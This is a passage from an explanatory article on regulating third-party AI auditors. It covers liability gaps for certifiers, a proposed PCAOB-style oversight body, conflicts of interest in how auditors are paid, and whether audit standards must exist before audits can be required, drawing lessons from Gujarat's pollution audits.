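Victims in the EU may find it hard to bring such a case. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance but gives victims no right to claim damages from them. Langenbucher thinks the insurance is more likely meant to protect the companies being assessed than victims. The EU's updated law on defective products covers software makers but not their certifiers. A proposed directive on AI liability wouldn't have covered certifiers either, and the Commission withdrew it in October 2025. That leaves national law, under which German and French courts disagreed about PIP.

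Auditors also need some protection. A company could sue an auditor for publishing a damaging conclusion, and even a weak lawsuit might bankrupt a small nonprofit auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbor" for good-faith audits and safety research if auditors follow established practices. They also want to avoid a gap in liability. The law could do this by protecting careful auditors from lawsuits by the companies they audit, while still letting people harmed by a careless audit sue the auditor.

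### A regulator for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit like the PCAOB. The government would have final approval of its standards, which would give the nonprofit public authority while letting it work at the speed of a private organization. They also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that a company can't shop for easier terms. People would have to wait before moving between an audit firm and an AI company.

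The paper calls for urgent work on new ways to pay auditors, so that they depend less on the companies they audit. An oversight board modeled on the PCAOB would not remove that dependence, because companies would still pay their own auditors. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organizations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the subject well, but their organizations could gain clients if audits became standard.

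A new regulator would have to hire from the same small group of experts as the auditors and the AI companies, and it could end up depending on the auditors it supervises to understand the field. The federal proposals to license private verification organizations would give a similar job to a government official, who would have stronger legal powers but might lose interest after an election.

Using government auditors would avoid the payment problem, but governments would need many more skilled staff. Public inspectors can also fail. Gujarat turned to private auditors because its own inspections weren't controlling pollution. A mixed system, in which private auditors do the full audits and a small public team repeats a random sample of the work, would cost less than a fully public one. In Gujarat, checking one reading in five was enough to support a large improvement when combined with changes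 to how auditors were chosen and paid.

### Do standards have to come first?

Business groups argue that lawmakers shouldn't require AI audits, or designate auditors, until there are agreed standards and enough qualified people. Without a standard, two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same system, and a regulator couldn't tell which had done a bad job. Companies might pay for audits that mean little, and the public might trust those audits anyway.

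This is a serious objection to requiring auditors to decide whether an advanced model is safe enough, but it is much weaker for simpler questions. New York City has defined how to calculate an impact ratio, so a second auditor can check the first one's arithmetic. An auditor can also establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised, even if there is no agreement on which tests are best.

A clear standard wouldn't make auditors honest either. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, but auditors falsely reported almost 29% of readings as within the limits. A regulator can already punish fabricated data, hidden payments and auditors who assess their own work, because none of these depends on an unsettled technical question. Lawmakers could start with audits of measurable results and of companies' own promises, check the auditors from the beginning, and add harder questions as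 the methods improve.
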